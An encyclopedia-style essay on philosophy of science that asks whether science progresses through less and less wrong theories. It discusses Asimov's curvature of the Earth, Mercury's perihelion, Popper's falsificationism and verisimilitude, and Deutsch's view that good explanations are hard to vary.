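# Is science a series of less and less wrong theories? Popper, Deutsch and their critics

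## What it means to call science a series of less wrong theories

To call science a series of less and less wrong theories is to say that every scientific theory is mistaken but improves on the one before it, and that scientific knowledge consists in this improvement. The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) gave this view its classic form, and the physicist David Deutsch has since defended a bolder version. Of the view's many opponents, some think that much of science is simply true, some prefer to talk about how probable a theory is, and some doubt that scientific progress has much to do with truth at all.

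### The shape of the Earth

*The Relativity of Wrong*, by the science writer Isaac Asimov (1989), makes a simple case for this view in reply to a letter from a student of English literature. The student argued that people in every century had thought they understood the universe and had turned out to be wrong, so the one sure thing about modern knowledge is that it is wrong too. Asimov agreed that people were wrong to think the Earth was flat, and wrong to think it was spherical. But he replied that anyone who thought the two beliefs were equally wrong held a view "wronger than both of them put together".

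He supported this by calculating the curvature of the Earth's surface, meaning how far it falls away from flatness over a given length. On a flat Earth the drop is zero. On a sphere about 25,000 miles around, the size that the Greek scholar Eratosthenes worked out from the lengths of shadows, it is about 8 inches over one mile. Nobody notices 8 inches in a mile of bumpy ground, which is why the flat-Earth theory lasted so long. But the drop grows with the square of the distance and reaches about 67 feet over ten miles, enough to make ships disappear hull-first over the horizon.

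The theory that the Earth is a sphere was also slightly wrong. Newton showed that a rotating body must bulge at its equator, and eighteenth-century surveyors confirmed that the Earth does. It is about 44 kilometers wider through the equator than through the poles, a difference of a third of one percent. The curvature of this flattened sphere ranges from 7.973 to 8.027 inches per mile. In 1958 measurements from the satellite Vanguard I showed that the bulge is slightly larger south of the equator than north of it. This makes the Earth slightly pear-shaped, but its shape departs from the flattened sphere by only yards, which changes the curvature by millionths of an inch per mile.

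So the corrections shrink, from 8 inches to less than three hundredths of an inch and then to almost nothing. The example persuades because every theory in it gives a value for the same quantity, and modern measurements let us check the old values. But one difference between the theories can't be measured in inches. A flat Earth must either go on forever or have an edge, as Asimov himself remarks, while a sphere is finite and has no edge.

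Asimov ends by suggesting that theories are "not so much wrong as incomplete", but his own example does not support this. The theory that the Earth is a sphere doesn't just leave out truths, because it implies that all the Earth's diameters have the same length, which is false.

### Newton and Einstein

Newton's theory of gravity and its replacement, Einstein's general relativity of 1915, are a harder case. Their predictions nearly agree, as Mercury's orbit shows. The orbit is an ellipse, and its nearest point to the Sun, the perihelion, slowly shifts around the Sun. *Precession of Mercury's Perihelion from Ranging to the MESSENGER Spacecraft* (Park, Folkner and colleagues, 2017) puts the rate at 575.31 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). About 92 percent of this comes from the pull of the other planets, which Newton's theory accounts for. Nearly all the rest, 42.98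 arcseconds, is an effect of relativity. Since Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, Newton's theory is off by roughly a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit. Some nineteenth-century astronomers attributed the discrepancy to an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. Einstein's theory yields the missing 43 arcseconds with no adjustment, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Precession of the perihelion of Mercury*.

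The other famous test concerns starlight that grazes the Sun. If light falls as a particle moving at the speed of light would fall, Newton's theory gives a deflection of 0.875 arcseconds. General relativity gives 1.75, because the curvature of space near the Sun adds a second bending as large as the first, as Will (2014) explains in *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light*. British expeditions to the eclipse of 1919 measured 1.60 ± 0.31 arcseconds on Principe and 1.98 ± 0.12 in Brazil. Those error bars are wide, and astronomers argued about the data for decades. Radio measurements have since settled the matter, and they match general relativity's prediction to within hundredths of a percent. At the eclipse of 2017, Donald Bruns measured 1.751 ± 0.060 arcseconds with high-quality amateur equipment, a result that *A Century of Light-Bending Measurements* (2020) describes for classroom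 use.

Newton's theory was wrong about the deflection of starlight by less than an arcsecond, but also by a factor of two, so how close it came depends on whether one uses the absolute or the relative error. *The 1919 eclipse results which verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (2020) mentions in passing that a physicist who took light to be a wave would have expected no deflection at all from Newton's theory. The theory gives a figure only when combined with an assumption about light.

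The two theories nearly agree in their numbers, but not on what gravity is. For Newton it is a force, with which the Sun pulls Mercury out of the straight line it would otherwise follow. General relativity has no such force. Mass curves spacetime, and a freely falling body follows a geodesic, the straightest path that curved spacetime allows (Will (2014) gives the postulates in *Was Einstein Right?*). We can measure the small gap between 8 inches and 8.027 inches, but there is no such gap to measure between a force and no force. If Einstein is right, Newton's central statement about gravity is false. Anyone who holds that Newton was nearly right therefore has to specify whether they mean only his predictions or also his account of what there is in the world. Deutsch's answer depends on what the two explanations have in common.

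### Four claims

It is tempting to accept or reject the less-wrong view whole. It is better to take it apart, because it combines four claims:

1. Every scientific theory, the best present ones included, is false (the falsity claim).
2. One false theory can be closer to the truth than another (the ranking claim).
3. Later theories are, on the whole, closer to the truth than the theories they replaced (the progress claim).
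4. Scientific knowledge consists in this ranking of theories and not in a stock of true statements (the knowledge claim).

Asimov's correspondent accepted only the falsity claim, holding that all theories are wrong and none is less wrong than another. Someone else might accept only the ranking claim, and think that some errors are worse than others, but that most of what is in a chemistry textbook is exactly true and the history of science has no direction. The progress claim does not need a ranking of falsehoods, because perhaps scientists make mistakes until they find the truth and then keep it, in which case later theories are better because they are true.

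The knowledge claim is the hardest to separate from the others, because it involves a ranking. But a person could hold that scientific knowledge is knowledge of which theory is better, and also accept that a few theories happen to be true and that whole fields sometimes go backward for a century. They could even take "better" to mean that a theory has stood up to more tests, rather than that it is closer to the truth. This view would differ from Popper's and Deutsch's, but it would still treat scientific knowledge as a ranking of theories.

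The idea that science is a series of less wrong theories depends mainly on the claim that false theories can be ranked by how wrong they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains why. If inquiry aims at the truth and its theories are false and give way to other false theories, it can progress toward that aim only if some falsehoods are closer to the truth than others. Otherwise, each new false theory would be as far from the truth as the one it replaced.

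The claim that our theories are false is easily confused with fallibilism, the view that any belief or theory could be mistaken. An accountant can admit that her total might be wrong even when it is right to the cent. In the same way, every theory in present-day physics could be open to doubt and also true. Getting from "could be false" to "is false" takes a further argument, which writers do not always give. The Stanford entry uses "fallibilism" for the stronger view that our theories are false or very likely to be.

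One such argument is that relativity and quantum mechanics are incompatible, as Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (1)* points out, so they cannot both be true. This shows that at least one of them is false, but not that both are, let alone every theory in biology or chemistry. The claim of falsity also cannot cover every statement, because if "the Earth is a perfect sphere" is false, then "the Earth is not a perfect sphere" is true. It has to be about theories, which are large bodies of general and detailed statements in which a single error makes the whole false.

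### Proof and refutation

A statement is true, in the everyday sense used here, if it agrees with the facts, whether or not anybody knows that it does. A theory commits its holder to its logical consequences. Statement B is a logical consequence of statement A if A cannot be true while B is false. A true statement therefore has only true consequences, while a false statement has both true and false ones. For example, "there are 9 planets in the solar system" implies that there are more than 5, which is true, and that there are more than 8, which is false. A false theory can therefore get a great deal right, as Newton's did.

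The standard reason for thinking that nobody can prove a scientific theory true comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a chapter of a book published in 1748, he asked what justifies reasoning from cases we have observed to cases we have not, which is now called induction. For example, if the bread I ate yesterday nourished me, why should I expect the next loaf to do so?

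Inductive inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, a premise that Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* calls the uniformity principle. Hume argued that logic cannot establish this principle, because denying it involves no contradiction. We can imagine, for example, something that falls from the clouds, looks like snow and tastes of salt. Experience cannot establish it either, since any argument from past uniformity to future uniformity already assumes the principle. Hume attributed people's expectations about unobserved cases to custom rather than reasoning, but he never suggested that people should abandon them. Philosophers have since proposed many solutions, including arguments that the conclusion of an induction is at least probable, but Henderson notes that a significant number of philosophers think the problem insoluble.

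Hume's argument does not apply to refutation, because refutation uses no induction. A million white swans do not prove the law that all swans are white, since the next swan may be black, but one black swan refutes it. A claim that something exists can be proved by a single example, such as one unicorn, but failing to find a unicorn, however long we search, cannot show that there are none. Most scientific laws are universal statements like the one about swans, which, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* puts it, "can never be conclusively verified". Popper built his theory of testing on this difference between verifying a law and refuting it.

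The difference holds in logic, but practice is messier. Someone who reports a black swan may have seen a goose. A failed prediction may also be the fault of some other assumption. When Mercury's orbit did not match the predictions of Newton's theory, astronomers searched for an unseen planet, Vulcan, which they hoped would explain the mismatch. Even a clean refutation provides only part of what the less-wrong view needs. Finding out that the Earth is not flat rules out one shape, but it does not show whether a cube or a sphere is nearer the truth.

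### Closeness to the truth

The less-wrong view requires that a theory can usually be ranked against its successor, but not that every pair of theories can be ranked. Asimov's curvatures form a total ordering, in which any two items can be compared, because one of two different numbers is always larger. Theories may allow only a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose one almanac is right about tides and wrong about eclipses, and another is right about eclipses and wrong about tides. Neither is better overall unless someone decides how much tides and eclipses each matter. An almanac that is right about both is better than either of them, whatever that decision would be.

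Closeness to the truth also differs from the probability of being true. The Stanford entry illustrates this with the number of planets in the solar system, which is 8.

| Statement | True or false | Probability on present evidence | Closeness to the whole truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are 8 planets | True | Very high | It is the whole truth on this question |
| There are 7, 8 or 9 planets | True | At least as high | Fairly close |
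| There are 9 planets | False | Practically nil | Close |
| There are 9 billion planets | False | Practically nil | Very far |
| There are 0 or more planets | True | Certain | Far, since it leaves every number open |

The statement that the solar system has 9 planets is wrong by only one, while the statement that it has 0 or more is certainly true but uninformative. Most people will judge the false statement closer to the whole truth, although the encyclopedia calls this judgment only "arguably" correct, and some definitions of closeness to the truth rule it out.

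Probability differs from closeness to the truth because adding detail to a statement never makes it more probable, but can bring it closer to the whole truth if the detail is accurate. The more a statement rules out, the more ways it can be wrong, so a scientist who cared only about being probably right would do best to say almost nothing. *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness*, a supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concludes that of all the true statements on a subject, the complete truth is the closest to the truth and the least probable on the evidence.

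The less-wrong view needs this distinction. Anyone who accepts the evidence against the flat Earth and against Newton's theory gives each a practically zero probability of being exactly true. If Newton's theory is still a better account of its subject than the flat Earth theory is of its own, something other than the probability of being true must make it better.

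## Popper: conjectures, refutations and approach to the truth

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, Popper (1959) argued that although nobody can prove a theory, scientists should prefer the theory that makes riskier claims and has stood up to harder tests. He added only around 1960 that such a theory may also be closer to the truth, and the less-wrong view depends on that addition.

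### From one problem to the next

Popper (1966), in *Objective Knowledge*, summed up the growth of knowledge in a schema of four steps:

P1 → TT → EE → P2

P1 is a problem. TT is a tentative theory proposed as a solution. EE is error elimination, the attempt to find the theory's errors through criticism and experiment. P2 is the new problem or problems that this criticism reveals.

The schema starts with a problem because observation needs a question. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper remarks that he would hardly know how to obey an order to record what he is now experiencing, since he could report that he is writing, that a bell is ringing, or that a newsboy is shouting in the street. However many such reports people collected, they would never add up to a science.

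The tentative theory is a guess, or conjecture. In Popper's view scientists do not derive it from observations, and it may come from anywhere, even a myth. He thinks they should propose several guesses if they can, criticize each, and follow up those that lead to the most interesting new problems. If the new problem, P2, is just the original problem, P1, in another form, the theory has only shifted the problem, and this can be a decisive objection to it.

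Newton's work illustrates these steps. His problem was to find one explanation for two sets of laws, Kepler's for the planets and Galileo's for falling bodies. His tentative theory was that all bodies attract each other. Astronomers looked for errors in it by calculating the planets' orbits, including the effects of their small pulls on each other, and comparing the results with observations. This eventually raised the problem of why Mercury's perihelion shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than those pulls explain. Kepler could not have posed that problem, because explaining the other 532 arcseconds requires Newton's theory.

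Popper suggested that we can best judge a science's progress by how much deeper and less expected its new problem, P2, is than its old one, P1. This measure does not depend on truth. He also applied the schema to living things. A species solves the problem of reproducing, its offspring then threaten to crowd out their parents, and some way of scattering the offspring solves that problem. The later species is no truer than the earlier one, so the schema alone cannot account for an approach to the truth.

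### Why Popper preferred bold theories

In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), a lecture he gave at Cambridge in 1953, Popper explained how he came to value risk. As a student in Vienna in 1919 he worked with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who traced much of human behavior to feelings of inferiority. Popper once told him about a child who did not seem to fit the theory. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child, and said he knew from his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that with this new case Adler's experience had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold.

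Popper was troubled that no human behaviour could count against Adler's theory. Adler could say that a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and that a man who risks his life to save the child also feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue. By contrast, Einstein's theory implied a definite shift in the positions of stars near the eclipsed Sun, and the absence of that shift would have refuted it. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it, and that a theory is better the more it rules out.

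*The Logic of Scientific Discovery* makes "forbids more" precise with four laws:

- p: Every heavenly body in a closed orbit moves in a circle.
- q: Every planet moves in a circle.
- r: Every heavenly body in a closed orbit moves in an ellipse.
- s: Every planet moves in an ellipse.

A circle is a special kind of ellipse, and planets are only some of the heavenly bodies. So p implies the other three laws, and q and r each imply s. A planet on a path that is not an ellipse would refute all four, but a comet on an elongated ellipse would refute p and not s. Popper calls the possible observation reports that contradict a theory its potential falsifiers, and the class of them its empirical content. By this standard p has the most content and s the least. The contents of q and r cannot be compared, because each law could be false while the other is true, so the ordering by content is only partial.

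As with the number of planets, the statement that says less is at least as probable. The law s is true whenever p is, so it cannot be less probable than p. Popper therefore did not want scientists to aim for high probability. Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, says that science seeks interesting truth, "truth which is hard to come by". Reciting the multiplication table would produce true statements, but it would not solve a hard problem in physics.

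But a theory's boldness is no evidence that it is true. Of the four laws, p is the boldest and also the most badly wrong, while the less bold s is nearly right. "All swans are green" is as bold as "all swans are white". A theory with more content can be right or wrong about more things, and only testing can show which it is.

### What a refutation rests on

To test a theory, scientists compare it with what Popper calls basic statements. These assert that an observable event is happening, or that a thing is present, at a particular place and time, as in "there is a black swan on this lake this morning". The law that all swans are white does not imply any such statement, or even that swans exist, but it does contradict the statement about the black swan. To derive a prediction from a law, scientists have to add initial conditions, such as the position and speed of Mercury on a certain day.

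This seems to reintroduce verification. Someone has to accept "there is a black swan on this lake" as true before it can refute anything, and the statement goes beyond what anyone sees, since calling the bird a swan implies a good deal about its anatomy and its parents. If scientists may not accept such a report after looking, they can never refute anything. If they may accept it because they have looked, they have verified something, and one may ask why they cannot verify a law by looking often enough.

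Popper replied that scientists accept basic statements by a decision, which they can always reopen. Any basic statement can itself be tested, and the testing has no natural end, so in practice researchers stop at statements that are easy to check and on which they are likely to agree. Experience may move them to accept a statement, but the statement cannot be justified by experience, "no more than by thumping the table". Popper compared the decision to the verdict of a jury, which answers a definite question under rules of procedure. The court then proceeds as if the answer were true, though a higher court may still quash it. He also likened science to a building on piles driven into a swamp. The builders stop when the piles are firm enough to carry the structure for the time being, without having reached solid ground.

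Popper also did not think one stray report could refute a theory. He required a reproducible effect that others can check. His example is a family of white ravens in the New York zoo, which would refute the law that all ravens are black. If the birds died before a skeptic arrived, the skeptic could still consult witnesses and documents.

This reply preserves the difference between proof and refutation, but it leaves a refutation only as firm as the report it rests on. "Refuted" therefore does not mean "proved false", and scientists sometimes have to withdraw a refutation. Popper's comparison with a jury also partly undermines his position. Courts keep to rules of evidence because they expect verdicts reached under those rules to be true more often than guesses. If the rules for accepting basic statements deserve the same trust, then experience does lend those statements some support, which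 Popper denied.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Even when nobody doubts the observation, it may be unclear what it refutes. A prediction about a planet depends on Newton's law, the masses and positions of the known bodies, and the assumption that no unknown body is near enough to matter. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is wrong, but logic alone cannot determine which. Popper accepted this in 1934, and wrote that often only the investigator's scientific instinct suggests which assumption to change.

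By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its calculated path, an apparent refutation of Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England both kept Newton's law and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. They calculated from the deviations where an unseen planet would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin observatory, found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had calculated, and the discovery became one of the greatest successes of Newton's theory.

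In 1859 Le Verrier tried the same approach with Mercury, attributing its excess shift to an unseen planet, or a group of smaller bodies, between Mercury and the Sun. Several observers thought they saw the planet, which was named Vulcan, but none of the sightings was confirmed. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing the law instead. If gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2, Mercury's perihelion advances by an extra tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, which adds up to the missing 43 arcseconds per century. Einstein's theory eventually replaced the law altogether.

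Popper held that scientists may add an auxiliary hypothesis to save a theory only if it makes the whole system more testable. This rule does not always clearly separate evasions from legitimate additions. In 1934 he condemned the proposal of the physicists Lorentz and FitzGerald that moving bodies contract, which explained why an experiment had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. He wrote that the proposal had no testable consequences of its own. In a later note he admitted that this was a mistake and that the proposal was testable, but less so than Einstein's special relativity.

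But the Neptune and Vulcan hypotheses both satisfy the rule, because astronomers could work out from each one where to point their telescopes. Before they looked, they could not have learned from the method that one anomaly came from a hidden planet and the other from a fault in the law.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine drew the stronger conclusion from cases like these that we can only ever test whole systems of belief. Popper answered that critics cannot question everything at once, so they treat most of what they believe as background knowledge and question one part at a time, though they may question any part later. He granted that critics often have to guess which part is wrong, but thought this no threat to someone who already holds that all theories are guesses. He also argued that scientists can sometimes identify the false assumption, because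 a counterexample may satisfy every axiom of a theory except one.

The last argument does not help much with Mercury. Mercury's orbit fits both Newton's law with a hidden planet and a slightly different law without one. The case of Uranus was settled by a success, when astronomers saw the hidden planet, Neptune. Popper came close to making this point. He wrote that we can locate our errors only because some theories succeed for a while, and that an unbroken run of refuted theories would leave us "bewildered and helpless".

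### Corroboration

Popper calls a theory corroborated when it survives severe tests. A test is severe if our background knowledge, without the theory, would lead us to expect the prediction to fail. The eclipse of 1919 was a severe test of Einstein's theory, because without the theory physicists would have expected the starlight to bend half as much or not at all. Popper points out that a test becomes less severe with repetition. Once a theory has passed it many times, everyone expects the result, and another success adds little corroboration.

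Corroboration is not the probability that a theory is true. Popper considered several ways of turning a theory's record into a probability and found that each failed. If the probability were the share of observations that agree with the theory, a theory refuted by every second observation would have a probability of one half, although it is plainly false. If it were the ratio of tests passed to tests not yet attempted, it would always be zero. These arguments count against the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who wanted to reduce a theory's probability to a frequency, but not against people who use "probability" to mean a degree of belief. Popper's point about content applies more widely, because the theories scientists most value imply a great deal, which makes them less probable than their weaker consequences.

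A theory's corroboration is a record of how well it has done in tests so far. Whether a good record is a sign that the theory is close to the truth is a separate question.

### One refuted theory against another

A method of refutation sorts theories into those that have failed a test and those that have not failed one yet. This is enough to choose between a refuted theory and one that may still be true. But Mercury's orbit refutes both Kepler's theory and Newton's. In Kepler's theory the planet follows a fixed ellipse, so its perihelion should not move, and the error is the full 575 arcseconds per century. The error in Newton's theory is 43. Since both theories contradict the observations, refutation alone cannot rank Newton's above Kepler's.

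The gap is even clearer in the case of a theory of radiation that Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed in 1924. Experiments by Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger refuted it almost at once. Popper still admired it, and held that whether a theory fails after six months or six hundred years is a historical accident. If so, Newton's theory and this one have the same status as refuted theories, and the judgment that Newton's is much better must rest on what it got right.

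Refuting a theory removes an error, but it may not bring us nearer to the truth, because indefinitely many wrong answers remain and the next guess may be worse. Popper writes in the preface to *Conjectures and Refutations* that the refutation of a theory is always a step that "takes us nearer to the truth", but the tenth chapter describes a series of theories for which this may not hold. Each theory explains everything its predecessor explained, as well as the results that refuted that predecessor. Each also makes new predictions, which fail as soon as anyone tests them. Popper says that we would feel we were getting no nearer to the truth, and that we might well be right. Such theories are easy to make, because one can attach any fantastic untested prediction to an old theory and call the result new.

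He therefore required a good theory to pass some of its new tests before it fails. The philosopher Joseph Agassi, who had worked with him, rejected this as a leftover of the belief in verification. Popper conceded that there might be "a whiff of verification" in it and kept the requirement. He was right to keep it, but it means that refutation alone cannot account for progress.

Popper's 1934 book gave some grounds for preferring one refuted theory to another. Newton's theory has more content than Kepler's and has passed tests that Kepler's failed, and this remains true after both have been refuted. But the book had no concept of closeness to the truth, so Popper could not use it to argue that Newton's theory was closer.

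### How Popper took up truth

In 1934 Popper thought a logic of science could avoid the words "true" and "false" by talking about which statements follow from which (Healy, *On Popper on Truth*). He distrusted the idea that a true statement corresponds to the facts, because nobody seemed able to explain this correspondence. Sentences such as "this sentence is false", which is true if it is false and false if it is true, also suggested that the notion of truth might contradict itself.

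The Polish logician Alfred Tarski persuaded Popper that he could call theories true or false, and by the English edition of 1959 Popper no longer hesitated to do so. Tarski's definition of truth implies, to take the standard example, that "snow is white" is a true sentence exactly when snow is white. This looks trivial, but it mattered to Popper because it explains what truth is without any reference to how people might recognize it. A theory can then be true though nobody believes it, or false though there are good reasons for accepting it. Popper compared the truth to a mountain peak wrapped in cloud. A climber may be unable to tell whether she has reached the summit, but if an overhanging wall turns her back she knows that she has not.

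Healy explains that Popper needed the idea of truth to reject instrumentalism, the view that theories are only tools for making predictions. Engineers still use Newton's theory and are right to do so. A failed prediction helps to locate the theory's limits as a tool, but the theory can be false only as a description of the world. Popper's method makes sense only if scientists want to find out what the world is like.

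Healy doubts that Tarski's definition of truth gives Popper what he wanted. Tarski developed it for formal languages and considered it neutral between rival theories of knowledge, whereas Popper read it as a defense of the correspondence theory. The less-wrong view can leave this dispute open because it needs only the everyday idea of truth.

But truth alone does not close the gap, since Kepler's theory and Newton's are both false. In a lecture that he prepared in 1960, which became the tenth chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper admitted that he had sometimes spoken of science as getting nearer to the truth, but always with a "twinge of bad conscience". He now thought that he could defend such talk. He called closeness to the truth verisimilitude, and began with an informal list of cases in which a later theory seems to agree better with the facts than an earlier one:

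1. It makes more precise assertions, and these stand up to more precise tests.
2. It takes account of more facts and explains them.
3. It describes or explains the facts in more detail.
4. It has passed tests that the earlier theory failed.
5. It has suggested new tests that nobody had considered before, and has passed them.
6. It has connected problems that seemed to have nothing to do with each other.

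Newton's theory compares well with Kepler's on every item in Popper's list, and its later refutation does not change this. The list also agrees with most people's judgment about the shape of the Earth. But its items are symptoms of closeness to the truth, as Popper half acknowledges when he adds that the later theory corresponds better to the facts "as far as we know". A theory can have some of them without containing much truth. Astrology connects the positions of the planets with people's characters, which had seemed unrelated, but this does not make it any truer. The list also gives no guidance when its items conflict, for instance when a new theory explains more facts but fails a test the old one passed.

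Popper later defined verisimilitude formally by comparing the true and false consequences of theories, but this definition cannot rank any two false theories. He held that every statement is either true or false, and that closeness to the truth is a separate property, which false statements can also have. For example, "there are 9 planets" is false, but it is closer to the truth than "there are 9 billion planets". Healy objects to the idea of degrees of truth and asks what it could mean to call "snow is white" partly true, but Popper did not say that it could be partly true.

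### What falsificationism entails

In 1934 Popper held that scientific theories are guesses which nobody can verify, and that scientists should try to refute them and prefer the boldest ones that have survived. This view, falsificationism, entails fallibilism about theories. It allows the falsity claim, that every theory is false, but does not entail it. Popper says that scientists may hit on a true theory without being able to know that they have. He expected even the best theories to give way to better ones, but he could not derive this from his method. Showing that all theories are false would take another premise, such as one about the fate of earlier theories.

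The claim that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another needs a premise that Popper's 1934 book does not supply. Someone could accept everything in the book and still hold that all false theories are equally far from the truth. Popper meant the idea of verisimilitude, or closeness to the truth, to fill this gap.

The progress claim, that later theories are on the whole closer to the truth, requires the ranking claim and two further conditions. Theories that do better in tests must tend to be closer to the truth, and scientists must keep finding theories that do better. No method can guarantee this. Popper says that science needs luck and a world whose structure is not too intricate for us to understand. Scientists could follow his rules for centuries and produce only theories that fail their first new test.

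Falsificationism comes closest to entailing the knowledge claim, that scientific knowledge is a ranking of theories rather than a stock of true statements. If nobody can establish that a theory is true, scientific knowledge cannot be a stock of theories established as true. That leaves a partial ordering of theories by how much they rule out and which tests they have passed. The claim that this also orders them by closeness to the truth needs the same added premise as the ranking claim. Popper could call the ordering knowledge because he used the word for what books and libraries contain, whether or not it is true or anyone believes it. Philosophers who hold that people can know only what is true would not call it knowledge.

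## Deutsch: from misconceptions to better misconceptions

Popper allowed that scientists might hit on a true theory without being able to know it was true. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist known for his early work on quantum computers, does not expect any of our current fundamental theories to be true. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he proposes that we call theories misconceptions from the outset, rather than only after someone finds a successor. A blogger's *Book Review* quotes his example: "Einstein's Misconception of Gravity was an improvement on Newton's Misconception".

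Deutsch's proposal makes sense only if one misconception can be better than another. For Popper, the better theory rules out more and has passed harder tests. Deutsch accepts most of this but thinks a better theory is above all a better explanation.

### From "could be wrong" to "misconception"

In *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (2013), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, Deutsch extends fallibilism to everything people think or do, even 2 + 2 = 4. He argues for it with the example of a Catholic who believes that the pope is infallible when he speaks ex cathedra (with the full authority of his office). The pope announces that there is no force of gravity, and the believer has to find out whether he was speaking ex cathedra. An archbishop's word is not enough, because the Church does not hold that archbishops are infallible. Even a believer who was in the room may have misunderstood the Latin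 or relied on a misprinted list of the official requirements. Fallible people therefore have to use their own reason to identify and interpret an infallible source before it is of any use to them.

The story shows that nobody can be certain which source to trust, but not that any particular belief is false. Deutsch points out at the end that the pope would be right, since general relativity contains no force of gravity.

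Deutsch thinks knowledge is possible because the idea of error implies that truth exists and can be found. Error does imply that truth exists, but not that anyone can find it. He advises people to judge ideas by their content, so a patient should ask whether anyone has tried hard to find errors in the proposed treatment, not whether the doctor is more likely to be right than the patient. This is good advice for people who can follow the medical argument, but others still have to take someone's word that anyone has looked for the errors.

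Calling theories misconceptions requires a further argument, which Deutsch (2016) gives in *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory*. (Everettian quantum theory is the version in which every possible result of a measurement happens, each in a different universe.) He writes that if we expect anything, it should be that even our best and most fundamental theories are false. For example, he concludes from the conflict between relativity and quantum mechanics that "presumably both" are false, though he does not defend the "presumably".

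The claim is also milder than the word "misconception" suggests. In *The Reach of Explanations*, the first chapter of his book, Deutsch (2011) says that fallibilists expect their best explanations to contain misconceptions as well as truth. A theory can count as a misconception because of one mistake and still be right about nearly everything else.

### Why prediction is not enough

Deutsch compares science to working out a conjuring trick. Someone who has often watched a conjurer saw an assistant in half can correctly predict every time that the assistant will come back unharmed, without knowing how the trick is done. Understanding that takes an explanation, by which Deutsch means a statement about what is there in reality, how it behaves, and how that accounts for what we see.

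Even the prediction depends on some explanation. The spectators know that they are watching a trick, so they do not conclude that saws are harmless. But when something changes, they can no longer rely on their rule about what will happen. If a conjurer who makes balls vanish from under cups tried it with lighted candles, only someone who knew how the trick works could tell whether it would succeed.

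Deutsch thinks that Popper's demand for testable theories does not go far enough. Testable predictions have always been common. A prophet makes one when he says that the sun will go out next Tuesday. When the prediction fails, he reinterprets the omens and picks another date. He has proposed a theory, seen it refuted and proposed another, and he knows no more about the sun than before. Popper could reply that the new date breaks his rule against saving a theory with hypotheses that do not make it more testable. Deutsch thinks the problem arises earlier, because nothing about the sun led the prophet to choose Tuesday.

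In an interview that Naval (2023) published as *David Deutsch*, Deutsch described his emphasis on explanation as a footnote to Popper. He said the purpose of science is to find explanations, and testability matters only because physicists test explanations by experiment. In the 2016 paper he adds that scientists never test the overwhelming majority of theories that fit the existing evidence, because they reject them as bad explanations. For example, they can reject the theory that yodelling keeps winter away without running an experiment.

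### The seasons

To show what makes an explanation good, Deutsch compares two accounts of winter. In the first, a Greek myth, Hades, the god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone, the goddess of spring. Her mother Demeter, the goddess of agriculture, secures her release through a contract that requires Persephone to marry Hades and eat a magic seed that compels her to visit him once a year. Whenever Persephone is away, Demeter is sad and commands the world to turn cold.

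The myth that Demeter's sadness causes winter is a testable explanation. If it were true, winter would come to the whole Earth at once, and a visit to Australia would show that it does not. But its author could have told a different story that explained the seasons just as well. Deutsch makes up a version in which Persephone escapes and takes revenge each spring by blowing cold air into the underworld, which pushes hot air up into our world. Norse mythology attributes the seasons to a war that Freyr, its god of spring, wages against the forces of cold. Without their replaceable details, the Greek and Norse myths give the same explanation, that gods cause the seasons.

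A refutation would not have helped the Greeks much either. If they had learned that Australia has summer during the Greek winter, they could have said that Demeter banishes warmth from her own neighborhood and that the warmth has to go somewhere. A slightly different myth would have explained weekly seasons, or no seasons at all.

According to the modern explanation of the seasons, the Earth's axis is tilted relative to its orbit. For half the year the northern hemisphere leans toward the Sun, so sunlight falls more directly on it and heats it more. For the other half, the southern hemisphere does. The explanation needs every one of these details. The Moon could not replace the Sun, for example, because its position in the sky does not repeat once a year. We can also check the parts of the explanation without waiting for winter. Surfaces that slope away from a fire warm up less than surfaces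 that face it, and the axis of a spinning globe in space keeps pointing the same way. If the two hemispheres had summer at the same time, no small change could have saved the theory.

Deutsch calls an explanation of this kind hard to vary because changing its details would spoil it, whereas the details of a bad explanation can be changed freely. He also argues that a hard-to-vary explanation applies to cases its inventors never thought of, which he calls its reach. An ancient Mediterranean astronomer who accepted that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons would also have had to accept that the seasons are reversed far to the south, and that day and night each last six months in the far north. If he claimed that the tilt explains the seasons only in the known world, the tilt would not be their cause even there, and he could predict the seasons but not explain them.

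Deutsch's criterion that good explanations are hard to vary helps with a case that Popper's rules did not settle. Asaph Hall could change the power of the distance in Newton's law of gravity to fit Mercury's orbit because Newton's theory gives no reason for one power over another. Einstein's theory has no such power to adjust. But astronomers could not have used the criterion to work out that Neptune existed and Vulcan did not, because neither hypothesis was easier to vary than the other until people looked for the planets.

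Deutsch calls the tilt of the Earth's axis "the true explanation of seasons". He may mean only that it contains a great deal of truth. But taken literally, his proposal implies that this explanation contains a misconception, and it is hard to see what that would be.

### Refutation by a better rival

The 2016 paper gives a more exact account of bad explanations. According to Deutsch, an explanation is bad, or worse than a rival, to the extent that:

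1. it seems not to account for what it is supposed to explain;
2. it seems to conflict with explanations that are otherwise good; or
3. it could easily be adapted to account for anything.

The prophet's theory has the last of these faults. Newton's theory developed the first when astronomers found that it did not fully explain the shift in Mercury's perihelion.

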